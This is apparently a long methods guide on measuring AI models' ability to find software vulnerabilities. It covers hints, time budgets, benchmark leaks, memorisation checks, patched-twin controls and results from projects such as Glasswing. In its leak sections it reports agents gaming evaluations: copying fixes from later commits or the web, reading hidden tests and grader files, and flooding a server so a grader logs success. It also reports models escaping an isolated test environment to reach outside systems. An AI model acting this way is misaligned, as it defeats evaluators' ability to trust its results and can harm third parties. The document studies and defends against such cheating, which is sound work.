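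The unaided scores in CVE-Bench and BountyBench come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do much better without help. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities without special tools, scaffolds or prompts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (91%) to be real. The reviewed cases were probably not a random sample, so that rate may not apply to the rest, but 1,726 real flaws is far more than readers would have expected from any 2025 benchmark. Testers should therefore repeat the blind run for each new model rather than assume it needs the same hints as models did in 2024.

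### An informed run as a check on the task

A model may fail a blind run because the task itself is broken, for example if the tester supplied the wrong version of the code or left out a file that the flaw depends on. An informed run can rule this out. In Anthropic's study, Mythos 5 found each of the 21 bugs with at least one method once it had the rule, so none of its blind failures can be due to an impossible task.

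*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog I've done some things, uses informed runs in this way. The blogger collected flaws that Mythos had found and retrieved the code as it was just before each repair. Claude Opus 4.7 then had to identify each flaw when pointed directly at it, and the blogger checked some of the results by hand. Nine flaws passed. In the scored runs, each model received the file containing the flaw and could read the rest of the project, but the blogger did not tell it what to look for.

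MiMo and GPT 5.5 each found four of the nine flaws without raising a false alarm. With one run per flaw, that score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. GPT 5.5 Pro ranked first with 50%, but only because it used up its $100 budget after four flaws, two of which it found. One of the Gemma 4 models also found four, but it had extra attempts because its server kept crashing. These rankings are weak evidence of which model is best, though the low scores suggest that recognising a flaw when asked about it is much easier than noticing it in a file.

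The nine flaws cannot be used to calculate the effect of the hint on Opus 4.7. Its informed score is 100% because the blogger kept only the flaws that it identified with the hint. Some of those successes may have been lucky, so a fair comparison would need a fresh set of informed runs. The selection may also understate Mythos's lead, because it excluded any flaw that Opus could not recognise even when shown it, and a stronger model would have the greatest advantage on those flaws.

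The blogger argues that naming the file is "not a hint at all", because auditors normally check every file in a project. This argument, like Fort's defence of the single-function test, doesn't account for the alarms a model would raise on all the other files.

### Vary the budget

A hint may help a model reach the same answer sooner. In that case, the measured effect depends on when the tester stops the clock. Suppose that a model takes two hours on average to solve a task blind and half an hour when informed, and that at every moment it is equally likely to find the answer. (The figures are invented.)

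| Time limit | Blind | Informed | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% | 15% | 11 points |
| 1 hour | 39% | 86% | 47 points |
| 8 hours | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

The hint makes the model four times as fast throughout, but a tester with a one-hour limit would call the hint decisive, while a tester with an eight-hour limit would call it almost useless. Other hints supply something the model would never have worked out. Without such a hint, the model's score levels off below the score it gets with the hint, however much time it has. Only results at several time limits can show whether a hint saves the model time or makes up for an ability it lacks.

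The number of attempts also affects the gap between blind and informed results. If a model finds a bug in one of five blind runs and four of five informed runs, its chance of finding the bug at least once in three runs is 49% blind and 99% informed. With 20 runs, both chances are close to 100%. Mythos 5 might have found some of the ten bugs it missed in blind code review if it had been given more than three runs.

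A description can make an agent faster without making it cheaper or more successful. In CVE-Bench, the description cut AutoGPT's average time per task from 3,642 seconds to 264, but the average cost rose from $0.80 to $1.00 and the success rate over five attempts fell. Another agent, T-Agent, took slightly longer with the description. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a description has less to explore but may investigate in more depth.

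In BountyBench, costs fell as agents received more information. The five custom agents, whose costs the researchers could measure directly, spent a total of $796 without information, $711 with the flaw's class, $657 with the class and title, and $295 with the whole report. Part of this saving came from a rule that agents stop attempting a flaw after their first success, so agents that succeeded more often made fewer attempts. Cost per attempt would better measure how much work the hint saved.

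If testers record when each success occurred, they can use one long run to work out what the score would have been at any shorter limit. But if a model knows its limit and paces itself accordingly, they need a new run for each limit.

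## Search for hints nobody meant to give

A blind run is a fair comparison only if the model has to find the flaw itself. If the test environment still contains the repaired code, the model may learn the flaw's location from it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the hint makes no difference.

Researchers have documented such leaks most thoroughly in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of real software problems. Each task comes from a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that a developer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, and must write a patch, which hidden tests then check. The full set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that OpenAI published in August 2024, after engineers had screened out vague descriptions and unfair tests. Benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities share SWE-bench's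 weakness that somebody has already solved every problem, usually in public.

### Answers in the task text and in names

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 produced using a scaffold called SWE-agent and that passed every test. For 82 of them (33%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. One issue about the mathematics library SymPy included the exact code for the fix. Another 78 patches were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed because the tests were weak.

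When Aleithan and colleagues removed these cases, the model's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Leaked solutions account for only 3.6 of the 8.5 percentage points lost. Weak tests account for 3.4, and the rest comes from tasks marked as solved without a log showing that every test had passed.

The true figure may be below 3.6 points. A commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that SWE-bench's leaderboard rules forbid giving models the comments, and the count of 82 covers both comments and issue texts. GPT-4 might also have solved some of those tasks without seeing the solution. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but anyone who builds tasks from bug reports can still use its method of comparing each task's text with the fix.

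A file name can also give away part of the answer. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point to the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of over 80,000 small programs for testing security scanners. Its file names begin with labels such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection", so a model can name the type of flaw without reading the code. Korda and Evron report similar patterns in the OWASP Benchmark, another standard set. Test and variable names can leak answers too. A test called "rejects_oversized_header" (an invented example) reveals both where to look and what is missing.

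### Later repairs in the version history

Most projects on GitHub use Git, which records each change as a commit. A tester recreates the code as it was before a repair by setting the files back to an earlier commit. But the later commits, including the repair, may remain in the folder, and the command "git log --all" will list them.

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents had found repairs this way. One agent, quoted in a Hacker News discussion, noticed that its bug had been "fixed in later versions of pytest" and decided to apply the same fix. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that their code for removing later commits had missed some. They issued a correction and said the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs. Another commenter pointed out that the team had described its search as quick and preliminary, and that it had no automatic way to check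 old runs.

CAISI later searched its own SWE-bench logs for the same behaviour. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits in some runs, but never at the commit that fixed the issue it was working on. That supports the team's view that the leak had little effect on scores in 2025, at least for the five models in CAISI's logs.

To close this leak, Epoch AI deletes only the commit history after the date of the issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Other testers delete the whole history, which is simpler and safer but may lower scores slightly, because old commits can legitimately help explain a bug.

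### Answers on the web and in grader files

CAISI left the internet open in its SWE-bench runs so that agents could install packages. OpenAI's o3 used this access to download a newer version of the library it was repairing, and solved two of 498 tasks by reading the repaired code. On Cybench, GPT-5 found the secret string in online write-ups three times and o3 did so once. CAISI found no other model that succeeded this way, but its automatic search may have missed some cases.

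NIST also cites an experiment by Scale AI on agents that search the web to answer questions. Some agents found the benchmark, with its answers, on the site that hosted it. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

Newer models look up answers far more often. Jain's audit for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI reviewer to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history, because Cursor's copies of the tasks predated SWE-bench's correction. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

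Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the internet closed, except for a list of approved package sites.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | not stated | under 1 point |

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in successful runs on about 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it solved), but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up. The share of runs in which a model retrieved the answer is therefore a poor measure of how much the leak raised its score.

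The leak also affected rankings. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, ranked ninth in the open environment and last in the sealed one. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but these results make its own model look worse.

Removing one source of leaked answers can lead an agent to look for another. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes how the company removed the local commit history from its SWE-bench tasks. The agent then tried to copy the Django project from GitHub to search its commits for the fix. Poolside considered blocking GitHub altogether but found this harder than expected.

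Some agents reach the grader's files. Jain reports that one agent found a web page showing the hidden tests and the official fix, and that another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code. CAISI found that a Cybench settings file that agents could open contained the secret string.

### Answers in the model's memory

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, which make each other worse.

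OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the other seven had various faults. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

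A model that remembers the original repair can still pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Remembering the repair helped most on unfair tasks like this one, so a high score on the hardest remaining tasks had come to reflect memory as much as skill.

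OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its researchers had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could recite a complete repair. Jain later found Opus 4.8 retrieving repairs from the web on the same benchmark, so changing the tasks had reduced contamination, but a model could still look up the answers.

### A taxonomy of leaks by the safeguard they defeat

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the safeguards that fail to stop them. They use "contamination" broadly, to include answers that a model finds during the test. The table applies their five types to security, using invented examples.

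| Type | Example in a security test | Safeguard that does not stop it | Safeguard that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include the benchmark's tasks and answers | None of those in the rows below is needed | Keeping the benchmark private |
| Derivative | The benchmark is private, but the training data include the advisories behind it | Keeping the benchmark private | Checking where the material came from |
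| Temporal | The model must predict which parts of a 2024 program will need repair, and its training data include the repairs | Checking that the source material predates the answer | Using only questions still open at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The flaw is new but follows a pattern familiar from textbooks | Writing new tasks | Changing names and details, then comparing scores |
| Acquired | The agent finds the repair during the test | All of the above | Cleaning and isolating the environment, and reading transcripts |

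The taxonomy is useful because testers often cite a private test set as evidence against leakage, but keeping the test set private blocks only the first route. It does little to protect a security benchmark built from published CVEs, whose advisories and patches are public.

Angulo and colleagues divide acquired answers by whether the model gets them inside the test environment, on the open web, or beyond a barrier meant to contain it. In July 2026, models being evaluated on ExploitGym escaped the isolated environment and reached other organisations' systems. Whether a model acquires an answer depends on the particular run, so the makers of a benchmark cannot certify in advance that it is free of such leaks. Whoever publishes the score has to report what the run allowed. Angulo and colleagues provide a form for this that accepts "unknown" for each type.

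The categories in the table are hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used them on a set of system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of their disagreements were about whether the "acquired" category applied at all. A solution quoted in the task text also fits the categories poorly. The model receives it during the run, like an acquired answer, but does nothing to acquire it, and cutting off internet access would not remove it. The disclosure results were clearer, with none of the 38 documents in the final count addressing all five types.

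### Removing credit for leaked items

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tries to correct scores for contamination instead of only reporting it. It covers four public base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models produced the next questions in the test set, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

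An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, ignoring spacing and capitalization. By that rule, ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The researchers then marked every leaked item as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Change in rank |
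|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 1st to 4th |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 3rd to 1st |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 4th to 2nd |

The new ranking does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. Its OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions were not known to have leaked, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 91% overall. Either ERNIE could have answered most of the leaked questions without memorizing them, or it had also memorized many questions that it did not recite. The recalculated score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only how much of the original score comes from questions not known to have leaked.

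### Check the environment and the grader before the first run

The easiest check is to search for the answer itself. The tester first lists strings that should appear only in the answer: the secret string of a puzzle, the CVE number, the ID of the commit that fixed the flaw, and any line or function name that the fix added. The tester then starts the environment exactly as the agent will receive it, with the same permissions, and searches the file names, file contents, settings and full version history for each string. The tester should also try to download the fixed version from inside the environment. Working from inside matters because clean-up code can fail unnoticed, as it did for the SWE-bench team.

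This search would have found the Cybench settings file and the leftover SWE-bench commits, but it misses answers that are reworded or stored in compiled programs. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the data tool jq. The environment also had a newer copy of jq installed. The agent ran that copy, saw that the bug did not occur, and inferred that it had already been fixed. Searching for the text of the fix would not have found this clue, but running the bug report's example would have.

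The same comparison works on what models submit. A post on the benchmark's website, SWE-bench (2025), describes a script that checks whether each submitted patch contains the official repair verbatim, ignoring comments. Apart from one submission with a match rate of 78.7%, submissions to SWE-bench Verified matched the official repair on 6.7% of tasks on average and never on more than 13%. The 78.7% was probably due to an upload mistake, because the file also held entries for 1,736 tasks outside the benchmark and the match rate on the right 500 was about 3%. The script catches wholesale copying but misses repairs that the model has reworded, and a match may be a coincidence when the obvious fix is one line long.

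A second check before the first run is to send programs that do no real work through the full grading process: one that submits nothing, one that always gives the same answer, and one that does something crude. Any success reveals a fault in the grader or the tasks. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. A program that flooded every target would have exposed this loophole before any model took the test.

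A more determined search looks for ways to cheat. According to The Machine Herald's *Berkeley Researchers Hit Perfect Scores on Eight Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a team at the University of California, Berkeley obtained perfect or near-perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, without solving the tasks. This proves that the benchmarks were exploitable, but it doesn't show whether the models on their leaderboards had exploited them. This method also doesn't measure what a model remembers. A related check gives a program the options of a multiple-choice question without the question itself, because the options alone can reveal the answer.

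### Test what the model remembers

The direct method is to ask for the answer without showing the code, as Anthropic did in its study of 21 logic bugs. OpenAI automated a more persistent version for SWE-bench Verified:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, official repair and tests.
2. It questioned another model over as many as 15 turns, changing its approach according to the replies.
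3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the other model had revealed.
4. For strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the information away in its questions.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three target models could recite details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that one repair had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced another repair, with line numbers, from little more than the task's identifier.

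A correct recitation is strong evidence that the model has seen the answer, though not that it used the memory when solving the task. A failure to recite is weak evidence that it hasn't, because seeing the code may trigger a memory that a question does not. The fourth step is essential because a persistent questioner who knows the answer can easily hint at it, and the test would then measure the effect of the hint instead of the model's memory.

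Another method is to run the task with part of the input missing. If the missing part is necessary and the model still succeeds, the answer must have come from somewhere else. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the issue text, not the repository, and asked which file contained the bug. The models' accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on projects outside SWE-bench.

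A high score alone would prove little, because some issues name the file and a programmer who knows Django could often guess it. The 23-point gap between SWE-bench's projects and other projects is more informative. It suggests memorization, but the models may simply know SWE-bench's well-known projects better in general. This method can't distinguish contamination from familiarity with a project without a further check.

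One such check is to change a task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which the model Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. The study also compared scores on 89 programming tasks before and after small changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of that drop may only mean that the changed tasks are harder, so a model following a rule that the instructions now contradict is more specific evidence that it remembered the answer.

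Testers can also record when each task's answer first became public, then compare the model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. A sharp drop on the later tasks suggests contamination. For a vulnerability, the right date is usually the patch date, because a patch can be public before the CVE record.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) shows how comparing scores across a model's training cutoff can mislead. Szolnoki and Antal tested eight models on a sample of 200 Java methods and compared each model's overall F1 score with its score on flaws published after its cutoff. Six models did better on the newer flaws, including Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 0.444 to 0.480. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws may be harder. A difference in difficulty can therefore hide contamination, or look like contamination if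 the newer tasks are harder. The method also depends on developers reporting the cutoff accurately, and it misses anything an agent looks up during the run.

### Remove a suspected source, then read the transcripts

If the tester suspects a particular source, the clearest test is to remove it and run the same tasks again. Jain did this for the web and version history together by sealing the environment. A tester could also replace revealing file names with neutral ones, or delete a solution from the text of an issue. The drop in score estimates how much the source helped that model, but the method finds only leaks that the tester has thought of. It can also remove legitimate help. Jain's two changes took away old commits and online documentation along with the answers, so the 14-point drop for Opus 4.8 may include tasks that the agent could have solved legitimately with that material.

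Some tests have to allow web access. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component affects a particular program that uses it. The agents have to look up the flaw, as an analyst would. To keep them from also finding the answer, Shi and colleagues deleted the version history, kept the answers outside the environment and had experts write new labels that are not available online.

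Transcripts, the logs of what an agent wrote and did, can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated. The sign is an unexplained jump to the target, such as opening the flawed file first among thousands, using a name that appears nowhere in the task, or writing a finished repair before reading the code around it. The reviewer then works backwards through the log to find where the information came from. Sometimes the source is innocent, such as an issue that named the file or an error message that pointed to it. If nothing in the log explains the jump, memory is a likely source, and the tester can ask the model about that task directly.

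Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI uses AI reviewers for the first pass. CAISI staff began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and checked the flags by hand. They then refined the instructions with examples of what the reviewers should and should not flag. Several models reviewed each transcript, and their disagreements showed where the rules were unclear. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, particularly on puzzles with unusual hiding places.

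Transcript review catches web searches, Git commands and opened grader files because each appears as a step in the transcript. It is less likely to catch a repair recalled from memory, since the model may not mention recalling it. It also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, and Jain does not report an error rate for the AI reviewer behind the 63% figure.

CAISI also rewrote its prompts to say what agents may and may not look up. Its earlier prompts had left out some rules and worded others too broadly. The clearer rules reduced the reviewers' false alarms. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the model obeys them. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, and limits internet access in cybersecurity tests to package installation and a list of approved sites.

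When a tester finds a leak, NIST suggests discarding the affected runs or marking them as failures. Marking them as failures deters cheating but can badly understate ability. By Jain's figures, doing so would cut Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro from 87% to about 32%, although the same model scored 73% when it could not look up the repairs. Closing the leak and rerunning the affected tasks is better when possible.

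## Test on repaired code and on flaws nobody has found yet

Even after closing every leak, a tester may have a good reason to name the flawed function, for instance to measure recognition. A high score could then mean that the model understands the flaw, or only that it says yes when someone points at code. Two controls help distinguish these explanations. The tester can point at code that has no flaw, where agreeing with the hint is a mistake. The tester can also have the model search for flaws that nobody has found yet, so that no hint can reveal their location.

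### Code without the flaw

| Control | What alarms on it reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patched twin | Whether the model responds to the mistake or to the general look of the code | Harder to clear than ordinary code |
| Randomly chosen functions | How many false alarms a scan of the whole project would raise | Many are trivially safe, and a few may have unknown flaws |
| Decoy, a sound function that the prompt presents as the flawed one | Whether the model agrees with whatever the prompt suggests | Works only if it is as plausible as the real location |

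It takes care to collect reliable pairs of flawed and repaired functions, because a commit that repairs a flaw often changes other functions too. Several older datasets labelled all the changed functions as flawed. According to Ding and colleagues, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in one of these datasets, BigVul, really are. For PrimeVul, they kept a function only if it was the only one the commit changed, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. Their manual checks confirmed 86% of the labels from the first method and 92% from the second.

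Randomly chosen functions are closer to what a scanner would check. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 flawed functions and 25,216 sound ones. The five open models that Ding and colleagues trained on the dataset classified 96.7% to 97.0% of functions correctly, slightly fewer than a program that never raises an alarm would. When false alarms were limited to 0.5% of sound functions, the models missed 89% to 92% of the flaws.

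A tester needs many samples to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a model raises no alarms on n sound functions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 sound functions with no false alarms.

Decoys test whether a model reports a flaw just because the prompt names a location. The tester takes the exact prompt from the informed run and replaces the flawed function's name with that of a sound function from the same project, preferably of similar length and purpose. If, in a hypothetical test, a model reports a flaw in 90% of the real locations and 60% of the decoys, most of its successes could come from agreeing with the prompt. The nearest published evidence is the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, in which a false "VULNERABLE" verdict from an earlier scan made Claude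 Sonnet 4.6 flag sound code much more often. If an agent has the whole repository, a decoy also shows whether it will abandon a false hint and find the real flaw elsewhere.

### Score the pair

A model tested on both the flawed and repaired versions of the same code can flag only the flawed version, which is correct, or flag both, neither, or only the repaired one. If the tester gives credit only for the correct outcome, a model that flags everything scores zero.

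Ding and colleagues used this method in 2024 on 564 pairs whose two versions shared at least 80% of their text. The table gives their results for GPT-4, with two simple programs for comparison. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| | Correct | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed | Correct minus reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 67% |
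| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4, shown two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 points | 61% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 points | 58% |

The F1 score is a poor measure on balanced pairs because it gives the top rank to the program that flags everything. But the share of correct pairs can also mislead. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than random guessing, because coin flips get more pairs right. Coin flips for the two versions are independent, whereas a model tends to give the same answer to two nearly identical pieces of code, so it has fewer chances to get a pair right by luck.

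Subtracting the reversed pairs corrects for this:

correct − reversed = sensitivity − false-alarm rate

Any strategy that ignores the code averages zero on this measure. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 73 pairs right and 47 backwards. Luck would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 50. GPT-4 could tell the versions apart slightly better than chance, but far too poorly to be useful. Testers should publish all four outcomes so that readers can calculate either measure.

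Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built a similar test called JITVul from 879 pairs. The name stands for "just in time", because the model checks a function when a developer has just changed it. In that job the location is not leakage, since the change itself tells the reviewer where to look. The prompt also says that the function "may or may not be vulnerable". These are the results for GPT-4o:

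| What the model received | F1 | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The function | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| The function, with an instruction to reason step by step | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| The function and a fixed selection of related functions | 63.3% | 1.0% |
| The function and tools to look up related functions | 57.8% | 17.6% |

Ranking by F1 again almost reverses the right order. The plain prompt has the highest F1 because GPT-4o flagged nearly everything, and adding one instruction gave GPT-4o 15 times as many correct pairs. The highest share of correct pairs was 20.2%, from an agent using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Yildiz and colleagues report that reversed pairs typically became more common as correct pairs did, so some of the improvement may come from less consistent answers. These models are old, but the newer models Shahriar and colleagues tested on PrimeVul samples still had a precision of about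 one half.

### Give context without marking the target

The tests themselves may cause some of these failures. Ding and colleagues concede that asking about a lone function may be "asking an impossible question", because the answer can depend on code elsewhere. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that leaving out that code has made models look worse than they are.

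One of their examples is a function that joins pieces of a message and keeps the total length in a 16-bit number. Once the message exceeds 64 kilobytes, the number wraps around and the program reserves too little memory. The repair stores the length in a larger type. GPT-4o still flagged the repaired function, because the request for memory might fail. The helper function that requests the memory stops the program if the request fails, but GPT-4o had not received the helper's code. A careful human reviewer could have made the same objection.

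The study, called CORRECT, therefore added the functions, macros and type declarations that each target function depends on. It tested 13 models on 400 pairs. With the function alone, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time. With the added context and a new grading method, DeepSeek-R1 was right 67% of the time and got 37% of pairs correct. The models flagged both versions in only about 10% of pairs. These results, like ChainVul's, suggest that showing a model a function in isolation can lower its score.

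The grading also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the context. Under the new rules, an alarm on repaired code counted against the model only if it reported the original flaw. The context contained strong hints. Li, Xu and colleagues used their knowledge of each flaw to select the relevant code, mark suspicious lines with the comment "//potential", label unrelated parameters as irrelevant and describe the class of flaw. Both versions in a pair received this help, so the model couldn't use it to identify the repaired one. But the 67% measures how well the model does when it is told where to look and what kind of flaw to look for.

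A tester can supply context without these hints by choosing it with a rule that doesn't depend on the flaw, such as including every function the target calls, down to two levels, and every type it uses. Alternatively, the tester can give the model the repository and let it look up code itself, as Yildiz and colleagues did with three tools that return a function's callers, the functions it calls, and the code of any function. The tester has to treat sound functions the same way, or the presence of context will itself be a clue.

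For twins, the context should come only from code that the patch left unchanged, as in CORRECT. Otherwise, a helper function added by the repair could reveal which version is the repaired one. As a final check, the tester can give a model the context without the target and ask where the flaw is. If the model often guesses correctly, the context still contains a hint.

### Decide what counts as finding the target

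GPT-4o correctly called the flawed version of the message function vulnerable, but it had not found the overflow. Its stated reason, that the input might be shorter than 12 bytes, had nothing to do with that flaw.

To count as a match, a report should identify three things:

- the location, which here is the line that adds to the total length
- the cause, which is that a 16-bit number is too small for the total
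- the trigger, which is a message longer than 64 kilobytes

GPT-4o's report identified the right function but gave the wrong cause and trigger. Identifying the function deserves no credit by itself if the prompt supplied the location.

The CORRECT study gave credit if the true cause appeared anywhere in the model's answer, and did not penalise other guesses. This is fair to a model that finds a second flaw, but it also favours a model that lists many guesses. In the stricter of the study's two modes, a model that flagged repaired code for an unrelated reason had to ignore that reason and look again, up to four times. This keeps an unrelated answer from hiding whether the model would also report the original flaw, but each new round also reveals to the model that its last answer was not the one the tester wanted.

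A simpler solution is to sort every alarm into one of four groups: the target, another confirmed flaw, a false alarm, or unresolved. Only the first group counts towards the score on known flaws. The tester reports the second group alongside that score, so other real flaws count neither as hits on the target nor as mistakes. In CORRECT, GPT-4o did the matching using the patch and the public description, and people who checked 99 of its judgments agreed with 91. That is good enough for an average over hundreds of pairs, but someone should check by hand any result that depends on a single flaw.

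The choice of rule can change a score a lot. Epoch AI notes that the best models crash the program in at least 95% of CyberGym's tasks if crashes from other flaws count. It adds that the prompt does not make clear that models must use the described flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts the best CyberGym results at over 85%, so several percentage points of "misses" may be crashes from other flaws. The post calls CyberGym a "vulnerability-finding benchmark", although the standard setting describes each flaw to the model.

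### Flaws nobody has found yet

A flaw that nobody knows about has no advisory, no patch and no article in the training data. Finding one is therefore the clearest evidence that a model can discover flaws itself. The evidence is weaker if the flaw closely resembles an old one or turns out to have been reported already by someone else.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the most evidence of this kind. The table compares the May figures from Help Net Security with the latest figures from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard.

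| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

(Help Net Security gives 281 as the number of projects searched in May, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says more than 1,000.)

The 94.2% rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. The overall share of real flaws would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false and 99% if every one were real. The actual share is probably closer to 99%. Of the 4,476 candidates reviewed between May and November, 95.7% were confirmed as real, so the rate did not fall as the firms reviewed more of the list. However, the list was also growing, and newer models may have supplied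 better candidates. A random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would show what share of them are real to within about five percentage points.

In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "real" flaws also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Among the candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and people had checked by May, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% kept a high or critical rating.

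VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. The security company doubts the 94.2% and counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, against about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. The duplicates are a good reason to distrust the total number of distinct flaws, but they don't show that the flaws are imaginary. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, because maintainers have never received most of them. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checks the criticism against the dashboard and also finds it partly sound and partly a misreading. KIberblick adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

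### One project, scanned repeatedly

More detail is available for the data-transfer tool curl, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what happens to the reports. Curl was already one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had used several AI scanners on it. In May, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four findings as false positives, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, more precisely counts three false positives and one ordinary bug.

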